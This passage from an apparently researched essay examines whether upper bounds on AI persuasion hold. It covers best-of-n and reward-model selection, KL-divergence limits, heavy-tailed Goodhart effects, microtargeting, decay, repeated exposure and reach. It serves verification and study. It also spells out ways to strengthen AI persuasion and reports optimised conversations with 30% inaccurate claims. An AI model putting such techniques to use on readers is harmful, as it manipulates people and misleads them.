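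People can change sides without changing their opinion much. A participant who moves from 45 to 55 on the agreement scale counts as changing sides, while one who moves from 5 to 45 does not. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three questions to measure each opinion. This reduces random changes, but people near the middle can still cross it easily. The share of all readers who changed sides would also have to include supporters who became opponents.

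### Variances and repeated trials

If a text moved everybody by the same number of points, answers would vary as much among readers as among non-readers. A difference in variation therefore shows that individual effects differ. The standard deviation of these effects is at least the difference between the two groups' standard deviations and at most their sum. If the standard deviation is 25 points among non-readers and 26 among readers, the standard deviation of individual effects is between 1 and 51 points.

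A more precise estimate of how much the effects vary requires an assumption about which people the text moves. If the effect on a person is unrelated to the answer she would have given without the text, the variance of the effects is 26² − 25² = 51, and their standard deviation is about 7 points. This assumption probably fails for persuasion, because conversations with AI move people who initially disagree further than average. Such movement pulls answers closer together, which can hide large differences between individual effects. For yes/no answers, comparing variances adds no information, because the percentage answering yes already determines the variance.

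Repeated trials on one person could measure how she responds. Researchers would give her persuasive and neutral conversations in random order and compare her answers. If her answers vary with a standard deviation of 15 points for unrelated reasons, measuring her average response with a standard error of 3 points would take 50 conversations of each kind. In the first three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants held about four conversations each.

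Such a trial assumes that each conversation doesn't affect later answers and that the participant doesn't become tired or wary. In medicine, researchers can wait for a drug to leave a patient's body, but they can't make a reader forget an argument, so they would have to use a different issue each time. The result would show how persuadable the participant is in general, but not how much any single text affected her.

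In repeated trials, an undecided person might give different answers on different days even if nothing had influenced her, so a reader may not have fixed potential outcomes at all. According to *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), harm is then a chance event that can happen to almost anybody, including people whom the treatment helps. For example, a reader might have a 60% probability of supporting a policy without the text and 70% with it. If the two answers are independent draws, there is a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% chance that she would have supported the policy without the text but opposes it with it. She would count as driven away, although the text made her more likely to agree. A specification that limits the share of readers changed would therefore partly limit indecision. Limiting the change in each reader's probability of agreeing would avoid this problem,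 but a single answer per person cannot show that change either.

### Similar averages across groups

Some advertising researchers would reply that there are no large hidden differences between people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck conclude that the effectiveness of advertisements "does not vary greatly from person to person" and that large offsetting effects do not explain the small average. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) claims more broadly that everyone who receives persuasive information updates their views in the same direction and by about the same amount.

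But the evidence from the 2016 experiments consists of averages for groups, such as Democrats or residents of battleground states. Wu and colleagues distinguish differences that recorded characteristics explain (systematic) from those they do not explain (idiosyncratic). Comparing groups can detect only systematic differences. If an advertisement persuaded 10% of viewers and drove away 9.3% in every party and state, every group average would be 0.7 pp, and the effects would look uniform.

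The average effects also varied somewhat between groups. When Coppock and colleagues divided participants by party and battleground residence, they could reject the hypothesis of equal effects on favourability (p = 0.0002), but not on vote choice. The estimated spread in favourability effects was 0.15 points on the five-point scale, about twice the spread between whole experiments, though they still regard it as small. They did not test traits such as personality or interest in politics, and they do not claim that effects are completely uniform.

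The experiments on AI have the same limitation. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways and found that the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points across 49 subgroups. These figures are group averages, so one person's response could lie far outside that range.

Similar group averages make large offsetting effects less likely. If some trait made people react against an advertisement, it would probably be more common in one party, age group or region than in another, and the averages would then differ. The effects would cancel out in every comparison only if the trait were spread almost evenly across all the groups. That seems unlikely for election advertisements, which most people have seen many times and largely ignore. Similar averages are less reassuring about text that an AI writes for one reader, because the AI could exploit traits that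 no survey recorded.

A verifier that relied on this reasoning would have to add the probability that the reasoning is wrong to the bound's error rate, and the verifier could not estimate that probability from group averages.

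## Text optimised or targeted to persuade

The bounds on the next text's effect assume that it resembles a random draw from texts already tested, but someone trying to persuade does not choose text at random. A campaign may write many versions and keep the strongest, a developer may train a model on conversations that changed people's minds, and either may give each reader the argument most likely to work on that reader. These methods increase persuasion more when texts differ widely in their effects and when the persuader can tell which ones are strong.

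### Choosing the best of many texts

Suppose a campaign writes 1,000 advertisements whose true effects on vote likelihood follow a normal distribution, with a mean μ of 1.2 percentage points (pp) and a spread τ of 0.5 pp. These are roughly the values Hewitt and colleagues found for lower-level races in 2020. The 99.9% bound for a randomly chosen advertisement would be 2.7 pp, but the strongest of the 1,000 will probably exceed it. The counting bound also fails for the strongest advertisement, because the campaign chose it for its rank.

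If effects are normal, the expected effect of the strongest of n texts is at most

μ + τ√(2 ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 advertisements this gives 3.1 pp. The formula is slightly too high, since the largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the expected best 2.8 pp. The return to further searching is small. A million advertisements would raise the expected best only to 3.6 pp.

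The campaign cannot achieve even 2.8 pp unless it knows each advertisement's true effect. If the measured effects each have a standard error of 2 pp, the advertisement that tests best will seem to move vote likelihood by almost 8 pp, but its true effect will average about 1.6 pp. Testing with sixteen times as many participants would cut the standard error to 0.5 pp and raise the winner's average true effect to about 2.3 pp. Testing can still be worth the money, because the usual theories of persuasion are so poor at predicting which advertisements will work best. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that campaigns should spend more than a tenth of their media budgets on it. A widely used AI system might get similar information almost for free, if its users' replies show whether they have changed their minds.

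### A limit based on how far the texts have changed

Training changes the probability of every text a model might write, so there may be no list of candidates to count. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such a change. If Q is the distribution of texts before the change and P the distribution after it, then

KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

summed over all possible texts x. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new system writes only texts from the most persuasive half of the old system's output, each of those texts becomes twice as likely and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For the most persuasive 1% it is ln 100, or 4.6. If the new system writes anything that the old one never would, the divergence is infinite.

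Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses this divergence to limit how much a system's average score can rise. The score can be any number attached to a text, so here it can be the text's persuasive effect. The argument starts from a general inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any positive number λ,

λ × (rise in the mean effect) ≤ KL + ln E[exp(λ(effect − μ))],

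where E is the average over texts from the old system. Effects are sub-Gaussian if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, in the precise sense that the last term is at most λ²τ²/2. For a normal distribution τ is the ordinary standard deviation, but for other shapes it may have to be larger. Dividing by λ gives

rise in the mean effect ≤ KL/λ + λτ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/τ, so

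mean effect of the new texts ≤ μ + τ√(2·KL).

Mroueh points out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the tails of the old distribution and on how far the new distribution is from it.

For best-of-n selection, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. With 20 candidates this bound is about 2.05, so the mean effect rises by at most 2.0τ. The last column of the table gives the actual rise when effects are normally distributed and the selector knows each candidate's effect exactly.

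| Number of candidates | KL at most | Rise at most | Actual rise if effects are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.8τ | 1.6τ |
| 20 | 2.05 | 2.0τ | 1.9τ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.4τ | 3.2τ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.1τ | 4.9τ |

A verifier could use this result when a developer updates an already tested model. Software can estimate the divergence by comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same texts, so the verifier needs no new participants. But small changes add up over a long text. A divergence of 0.05 at each of 300 words totals 15, which makes the limit 5.5τ.

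The ceiling also applies only to the mean effect, so individual texts can have much larger effects. Suppose 0.1% of the old system's texts exceed some limit. Best-of-20 selection can raise that share to at most 2%, since it makes no text more than 20 times as likely. Another system with the same divergence of 2.05 could exceed the limit 39% of the time if its changes were concentrated on the strongest texts. Anyone writing a specification that limits single texts therefore needs to know how the developer changed the system as well as by how much.

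### When effects have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a limit on the divergence from Q limits the mean if Q is light-tailed, but not if Q is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If Q is heavy-tailed, then for any mean and any positive divergence, some distribution P has a higher mean and a smaller divergence from Q. The proof constructs P by raising the probability of outcomes above a threshold t to c/t. Those outcomes are all larger than t, so the mean rises by about c or more. As t increases, less probability has to move, and the divergence falls towards zero.

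An effect on a 0–100 scale cannot exceed 100 points, so persuasive effects are never heavy-tailed in this strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well. Effects like these can still make the formula's estimate far too low. For example, one in a million of a model's texts might move its readers by 80 pp, while the rest have a mean effect of 1.2 pp and a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, as before. The rare text raises the overall standard deviation only to 0.51 pp, and an experiment on a few hundred texts would almost certainly miss it. Yet a new version of the model could write such a text 18% of the time with a divergence of only 2.05, which would raise its mean effect by about 14 pp. A verifier who put the measured standard deviation into the formula would have expected a rise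 of at most 1.0 pp.

Mroueh also gives a limit that depends only on the range of possible effects. If effects lie between −100 and +100 pp, the mean can rise by at most 100√(2·KL) pp. This limit is 14 pp at a divergence of 0.01 and exceeds 100 pp at 0.51, so it is useful only for tiny updates.

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a different quantity, the error in a reward model, which is a program that scores a language model's outputs during training. The score combines true quality and error. If the error is heavy-tailed, training can raise the score indefinitely while true quality stays where it started. A persuader who relied on such a program might get text that scored well but persuaded nobody, which would be good for readers. A bound is instead at risk when the persuasive effects themselves are heavy-tailed.

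Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed scores. In one test, they scored 16,000 texts from a Llama model and got an approximately normal distribution. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but the gains were small and the inputs were extraordinarily improbable. Nobody has done this for persuasion, where testing 16,000 texts on 500 readers each would require eight million participants.

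### Training and prompting a model to persuade

In their 2025 experiments on policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

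With open models, this selection moved agreement with the policy by an additional 2.32 pp. The effect of the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 to about 9 pp, which made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o probably used about 50 times as much computation in its initial training. A large developer's limit on its own model would not restrict a small model optimised by somebody else.

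For models that companies had already trained by their own methods, the gain was only 0.63 pp, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 pp in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because these models produce more consistent replies. That fits the formula, in which the gain is proportional to the spread among the candidates. They also expect that selection could work better if the candidates at a given turn didn't all follow the same persuasion strategy, as they did here.

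Selecting at every turn optimises more strongly than selecting once, because the divergences add up. Seven turns with 20 candidates each can reach a total divergence of 14, which raises the limit from 2.0 to 5.4 times the spread between whole conversations. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* reports a similar advantage for choosing a text block by block, which generally needs only about a tenth as many candidates as choosing between whole texts for the same balance between reward and divergence.

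Further training to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations was much less successful, adding 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance. Simply instructing the model to use facts and evidence did about as well as the reward model, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 pp. Some other strategies, such as appealing to participants' moral values, did worse than no strategy.

To estimate what the best combination could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the effect of each mixture of language model, strategy, selection method and personal information. They used it to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, predicting each conversation's effect from data that excluded it. Those conversations moved agreement by 15.9 percentage points (pp) on average, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among participants who had initially disagreed,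 the figures were 26.5 and 15.2 pp. In the selected conversations, the AI also made about four times the average number of factual claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

That 6.5 pp increase came from models, prompts and selection methods that were all available in early 2025. A verifier who had tested only average conditions and set a ceiling of 12 pp would have set it too low. The 15.9 pp figure is an average over 500 conversations, which the researchers chose from those produced by the methods they happened to try, so optimised persuasion could exceed it.

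### Targeting voters and readers

Targeting can mean choosing whom to address or choosing what to say to each person. Campaigns have had some success with the first. The canvassing organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran large field experiments in several states early in the campaign. It found groups of persuadable voters who would have been hard to identify in advance, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman's data suggest that this worked, but only in some elections, and they found no clear evidence of groups that are persuadable in general. For a bound, this means the average effect on all voters can be close to zero even when the average effect on the voters a campaign contacts is not.

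The second kind, usually called microtargeting, has attracted more concern about AI because a language model can write a separate message for every reader. In 2023 Ben Tappin and co-authors measured how much campaigns could gain by matching existing messages to voters' characteristics. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that this matching had a significant advantage over untargeted strategies, but that the advantage depended on the issue. MIT News reports that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several.

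Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for individual Americans, using up to nine of each reader's demographic and political attributes. Some participants received a message tailored to their own attributes, some received one tailored to the wrong attributes, and some received the best message GPT-4 could write without personal information. The effects on support for the policy position, compared with a control group, were as follows.

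| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong attributes | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 pp | 8.0 pp | 6.4 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 pp | 4.2 pp | 11.9 pp |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 pp | 1.0 pp | 8.4 pp |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 pp | 0.1 pp | 1.1 pp |
| Weighted average | 4.8 pp | 3.1 pp | 6.2 pp |

On average, messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than untailored ones, and on two issues they were significantly less persuasive. Using nine attributes to tailor a message made it no more persuasive than using one.

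Results have been a little more favourable in conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three personalisation methods and found an average gain of 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The models received each participant's initial opinion and written explanation, and two of the methods added nine facts such as age, party and trust in AI. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, however, found that neither microtargeting nor interaction clearly beat a single generic message.

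The most striking claim for personalisation came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such information. Without those facts, the odds were 22% higher, which could have been chance. The article originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) put the difference at 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128% (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore no longer shows that personalisation helps, although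 a large benefit remains possible.

### Why the findings on targeting differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In the table above, messages tailored to the reader did 1.7 pp better than messages tailored to somebody else and 1.4 pp worse than untailored ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but they show how the same messages could support opposite conclusions. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* compares advertisements that suit a reader's personality with advertisements that suit it less well. It reports a small, consistent advantage across four studies, and estimates that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 readers. That comparison shows whether matching matters, but a verifier needs to know how much personal data adds to the best text a system could write without it. The untailored message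 is the right comparison for that purpose.

The outcome also differs, because those 2,490 readers are people predicted to rate an advertisement as persuasive, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. The distinction matters because, in experiments the paper describes on charity conversations, changing the AI's emotional language or personality altered participants' trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

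The personal data used in most of these experiments may also be poorly suited to tailoring. Somebody's age and party are weak clues to why they oppose sanctions on China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or stereotype them in ways that put their members off. Their participants hardly noticed the tailoring: they were only 4.3 pp more likely to say that a tailored message would appeal to somebody "somewhat similar" to themselves, and slightly more likely to suspect that an AI had written it. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring, which could help explain the more favourable results for advertisements matched to it.

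In a conversation, a model that answers a reader's stated objections is already tailoring its text to her, even in the condition that researchers call non-personalised. The gain of 0.43 pp is what a profile adds to that tailoring. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is no room for all of them, which would fit the larger estimate in that experiment. However, the interval around that estimate is so wide that the difference may be due to chance.

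A verifier would probably struggle to recognise personalised text by reading it. Salvi and colleagues compared features such as length, tone and analytical language, and found very similar distributions in text written with and without personal information. Warning readers is not a reliable remedy either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon et al., 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements in three studies, and the targeted advertisements kept their persuasive advantage.

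### Long user histories and live feedback

Given these results, allowing, say, 1 pp for personalisation seems reasonable when bounding the influence of a system that has only its readers' answers to a short questionnaire. The same allowance is a poor guide to an assistant that has talked with somebody every day for a year. Hackenburg and Margetts expect later experiments to find advantages that theirs did not. When Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that the null result was not conclusive, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and repeated that it may be a "lower bound" on what language models can do with personal data.

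Existing experiments could miss a large effect from targeting. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy. Half of readers move 10 points in response to the first and not at all in response to the second, the other half do the reverse, and no demographic fact predicts which half a reader is in. Each argument then has an average effect of 5 points in every demographic group, so targeting by age, party or education gains nothing. A system that knew which argument worked on each reader would achieve an average effect of 10 points.

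The system could learn from experience which kind of argument works better on a reader. Suppose her preference for one kind carries over from issue to issue, and her answers also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 points. After one conversation with each kind of argument, the system would pick the more persuasive kind 68% of the time and move her by an average of 6.8 points. After five conversations with each, it would be right 85% of the time and move her by an average of 8.5 points. Those ten conversations are not many for a regular user. A system with millions of users might need fewer, since it could learn from other people who write in similar ways.

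Whether readers differ this much is unknown, because similar group averages do not rule it out. There is also little evidence on live feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward-model selection is a simple version, since each choice took account of what the participant had already said. *Sensed but Not Told* goes further by studying an AI that adapts to people's physiological signals without telling them.

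Personalisation also creates a problem for the limit based on divergence. In the example, a system without personal data would use each argument half the time, and so would the personalised system, because half of its readers respond to each. The overall mix of texts would be identical, so the divergence would be zero even though the average effect had doubled. The verifier would have to calculate the divergence separately for each reader, which Mroueh's version allows if the reader's history counts as part of the prompt. Each reader now always receives one argument instead of either with equal probability, so the divergence is ln 2. The spread between the two arguments' effects on that reader is 5 points, which limits the gain to 5.9 points, and the true gain is 5. But the verifier would need to know how differently the two arguments affect one reader. The between-message spread in a published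 experiment describes averages over many readers, and in this example it would be zero.

The simplest remedy is for a developer to limit its bound to models with no memory of earlier conversations and no access to a user profile. Software can enforce these conditions, but they would make an assistant much less useful. Alternatively, the developer could test the assistant on people who have used it for months, randomly assign whether it can see their histories, and compare how much it persuades each group. The result would hold only for histories of that length, and only until the system had learned more from its users' reactions.

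## Duration, repetition and reach outside experiments

Researchers measured nearly all of these effects within minutes of the message. A vote or a purchase may come months later, after the reader has forgotten the text, read others like it or heard the opposing case. Most people may never see the text. To bound an AI system's influence on a population, a verifier would also need to know how much of the effect lasts, how repeated exposures combine and how many people the text reaches.

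### How quickly advertisements and articles fade

The fastest fading on record comes from a Texas experiment with about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the governor's 2006 re-election campaign, reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011). The researchers randomly assigned when each media market's television advertising began and how much of it ran, and followed opinion with a tracking poll. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the governor's standing was 4.73 pp higher in weeks when the advertisements aired. A week later, the effect was practically zero (−0.17 pp). At full volume, the campaign could shift 700,000 voters for less than $5 each, but the shift might be gone a week or two later.

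Some other advertising has had longer-lasting effects. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Hill and others in which the effects of campaign advertising decayed fairly rapidly but not completely. In the 2000 presidential campaign, some of the effect lasted at least six weeks.

The effects of written policy arguments seem to last longer than those of candidate advertisements. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested five newspaper opinion pieces in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). Reading one moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 8 points out of 100, and some effect remained a month later. According to Baum and colleagues, the effect halved over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. They suggest that opinions revert faster on subjects where people keep meeting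 new and conflicting information, as during an election campaign.

### AI conversations after weeks and months

Conversations with AI also lose much of their effect, though more slowly than the Texas advertisements did. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2025 policy experiments after one month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. After five weeks, the conversations and the video had each kept a little over half of their effect on an index of three immigration questions.

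The longest follow-up comes from the comparison of AI with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9). Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

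| Persuader | Outcome | Time since exposure | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising in Texas | Governor's standing | 1 week | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Agreement with a policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Index of immigration opinions | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Video of a teacher | Index of immigration opinions | 5 weeks | 56% |
| AI in the expert comparison | Agreement with a policy | Median 10 months | 14% |
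| Humans in the expert comparison | Agreement with a policy | Median 10 months | 5%, possibly none |

Retention also depends on how the effect is measured, so a rate from one measure can't simply be applied to another. The chatbot's and the video's effects on the share of people who supported lower college fees each fell from about 13 to about 5 percentage points, so about 40% of each effect remained, compared with 57% on the other measure.

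Conspiracy beliefs may be especially open to lasting change. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that dialogues with an AI reduced these beliefs for two months. Boissin and others later reported that AI reduces them even when participants think they are talking with a human expert. Costello and co-authors have since shown that AI can also persuade people to adopt a conspiracy theory, so lasting effects could be harmful. Not all such dialogues produce lasting change, however. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot that defied partisan stereotypes reduced polarisation at first, but the effect did not last until the follow-up.

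### Problems with follow-up estimates

In their study of the US presidential race, Lin and colleagues recontacted participants more than a month after the conversation and estimated that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. They based this estimate on how each person's change at the follow-up related to their change straight after the conversation.

This method can suggest persistence where there is none. Suppose that the conversation changes nobody's opinion and that every answer is a stable opinion plus a small random error. The answer straight after the conversation is then a second measurement of the same opinion, so it helps predict the answer a month later. The analysis would show almost half of the "effect" surviving, even though there was no effect. Lin and colleagues checked their method with simulations, but the first answer in these simulations contained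 no error. Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids the problem and puts retention at 26%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The results for vote choice are even less stable. At the follow-up, the difference between the groups in support for Harris was 3.0 pp, down from 3.1 pp, while the difference in support for Trump had fallen from 2.2 pp to 0.0 pp. There is no obvious reason why one effect should last and the other disappear, so chance probably explains most of the contrast.

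People who skip the follow-up create another difficulty. Lin and colleagues assumed, as a cautious check, that the 16% who did not return had lost the whole effect. This lowered their estimate from a third to a quarter. The assumption is cautious for somebody trying to show that persuasion lasts. For an upper bound, the cautious assumption is that everybody who stayed away kept the whole effect. In the expert comparison, about 31% of the participants in the opinion studies did not return, so retention could be as high as

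0.69 × 14% + 0.31 × 100% ≈ 41%.

This is surely too pessimistic, since people who skip a survey are unlikely to be the only ones whose opinions never fade. It also assumes that effects do not grow over time. The old "sleeper effect" theory held that they can, but Baum and colleagues say recent research has found evidence for it only in limited circumstances.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes two hypotheses for why effects fade. Participants may at first give the answer they think the researchers want and later feel no pressure to do so, or they may forget what they learned. If they were trying to please the researchers, the immediate effect overstated the influence, and a ceiling based on it is higher than necessary. If they forgot, the influence was real and a reminder might restore it.

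### Repeated exposure

Somebody who uses an AI assistant every week may hear the same side of an issue many times. Suppose that each conversation moves her opinion by e points and that a share r of the accumulated movement survives until the next conversation. Just after the nth conversation, the total is

e + er + er² + … + erⁿ⁻¹ = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

which approaches e/(1 − r). If 40% of an effect survives a month, about 81% survives a week, and weekly conversations approach a total of 5.3e. They get 94% of the way there in three months.

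However, effects cannot keep adding up like this. With the 9.4 pp average from the 2025 policy experiments, weekly conversations would move a reader by about 50 pp and daily ones by more than 300 pp on a 100-point scale. More plausibly, each conversation moves the reader a fixed share of the remaining distance to the furthest point she will go. If she would never move more than 40 pp and the first conversation moves her 9.4 pp, weekly conversations level off at about 25 pp. The 40 pp limit is invented, and measuring the real one would require long experiments.

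The constant rate of decay is also doubtful. If 40% of an effect survived each month, 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, would remain after ten months. In the expert comparison, 14% remained. The two studies used different models, issues and participants, but even the lower end of the interval for the ten-month estimate is 3%. The effect of the newspaper articles doesn't fit constant decay either. An effect that halves every ten days would fall to an eighth of its original size after a month, but theirs stayed at about half.

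These results look more like an effect with two parts, one that disappears within days and one that fades slowly. Suppose that 55% of each effect is gone within a week, while the remaining 45% shrinks by 11% a month. Then 40% of the effect is left after one month and 14% after ten, as in the two studies. If effects add, the slow part alone builds up to 17e under weekly exposure, more than three times the total under constant decay. It reaches three quarters of that level after a year.

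For any pattern of decay, the total under weekly exposure is

e × (R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + …),

where Rₖ is the share of an effect that survives k weeks. The small residue left after many months contributes to this sum every week. If even 1% of each effect were permanent, the sum would never stop growing. A follow-up after one month therefore cannot bound the total, however precise it is, unless the verifier knows how far repeated effects fall short of adding up.

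The research that Baum and colleagues review suggests that the effects of repeated exposures to a message add up to much less than the effect of one exposure multiplied by the number of exposures. In one experiment with partisan editorials, a second exposure moved people further, but by less than the first. In another, repetition added nothing. Hearing opposing arguments between exposures can undo the effect, and a message tends to move people less if they already know it from everyday life.

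Baum and colleagues tried to measure accumulation with news articles for and against legalising marijuana. They invited 7,393 people to three weekly surveys, and 61% completed all three. They found signs that the effect of a single article persisted for a week, but concluded that a proper test of accumulation would need an unrealistic number of participants. The number is so large partly because researchers need four groups to learn whether the first article changes the effect of the second: people who read neither, only the first, only the second, or both. The resulting estimate has twice the standard error of a comparison of two groups with the same total number of people. If the change is also half as large as the effect of one article, detecting it takes sixteen times as many participants as detecting that effect.

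Studies that change what people read or watch for longer periods are closer to daily life. Some researchers, including Broockman and Kalla, have paid people to alter their news diet, but Baum and colleagues point out that realistic designs often give up some experimental control. In one such study, Guess and others found little evidence that exposure to Fox News or MSNBC had a lasting polarising effect on attitudes. Six weeks without political advertising on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect. In regional data, long exposure to partisan channels is associated with changes in attitudes and votes, though viewers also choose channels that suit them.

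None of these sources replies to its audience, as a chatbot does. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Until somebody measures this, experiments with single conversations cannot bound the influence of an assistant that people use every day.

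### Who agrees to talk

Researchers pay survey participants to talk with a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who are willing to. Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework splits persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. They tried three ways of getting Americans to talk with a persuasive chatbot, and assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their survey, 5 percentage points.

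| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues calculated that a video advertisement on YouTube costs $100 per person persuaded, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But they reduced only the advertisement's effect to account for real-world conditions. They asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect an advertisement would keep in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530 per person persuaded.

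The chatbot's figures are optimistic in other ways. Chen and colleagues counted a conversation if the person wrote even one message, while the typical survey participant wrote four. They also count each persuaded person as a vote, although the survey measured support for a policy on college fees, and presidential votes are much harder to change.

Reach was a greater obstacle than cost. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than 1%. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. Newer models would help only partly. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, the average chatbot raised support for lower college fees by 20 percentage points instead of 13, but a more persuasive chatbot still has no effect on people who don't start a conversation with it.

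People who choose to start a conversation with a chatbot are not a random sample. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* points out that committed partisans may not seek out a chatbot that challenges them. The average effect among volunteers will then overstate the effect on the whole population, which is a safe error for an upper bound. The bound is less safe if some group that avoids surveys, such as very lonely or very trusting people, spends a lot of time with chatbots.

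The developer of a general-purpose assistant doesn't need to recruit an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk with such systems each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that some of these conversations concern politics and can shift political views. They argue that, for mass persuasion, differences in how many people see a message may matter more than differences in how persuasive it is. The low response to Chen and colleagues' advertisements is therefore much more informative about a campaign that has to attract an audience than about a developer that already has one.

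Competing messages can also cancel a campaign's influence. If both parties use equally persuasive systems on the same voters, many people may change their minds with little effect on the totals. This protection disappears if the developers of the leading models decide which positions those models will argue for.

### When opinions and actions diverge

Specifications will often concern what people do, and limits on opinion change may not help with that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the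 second.

The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the true correlation could still be substantial. The 95% interval for the first study runs from about −0.5 to +0.5. But the separate comparisons also suggest that a larger effect on opinions does not bring a larger effect on signatures. An instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. Its effect on signatures was 16.2 pp, compared with 23.7 pp for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

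Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. A text can thus change very few opinions and still get many people to act, and a survey of attitudes would not detect those actions.

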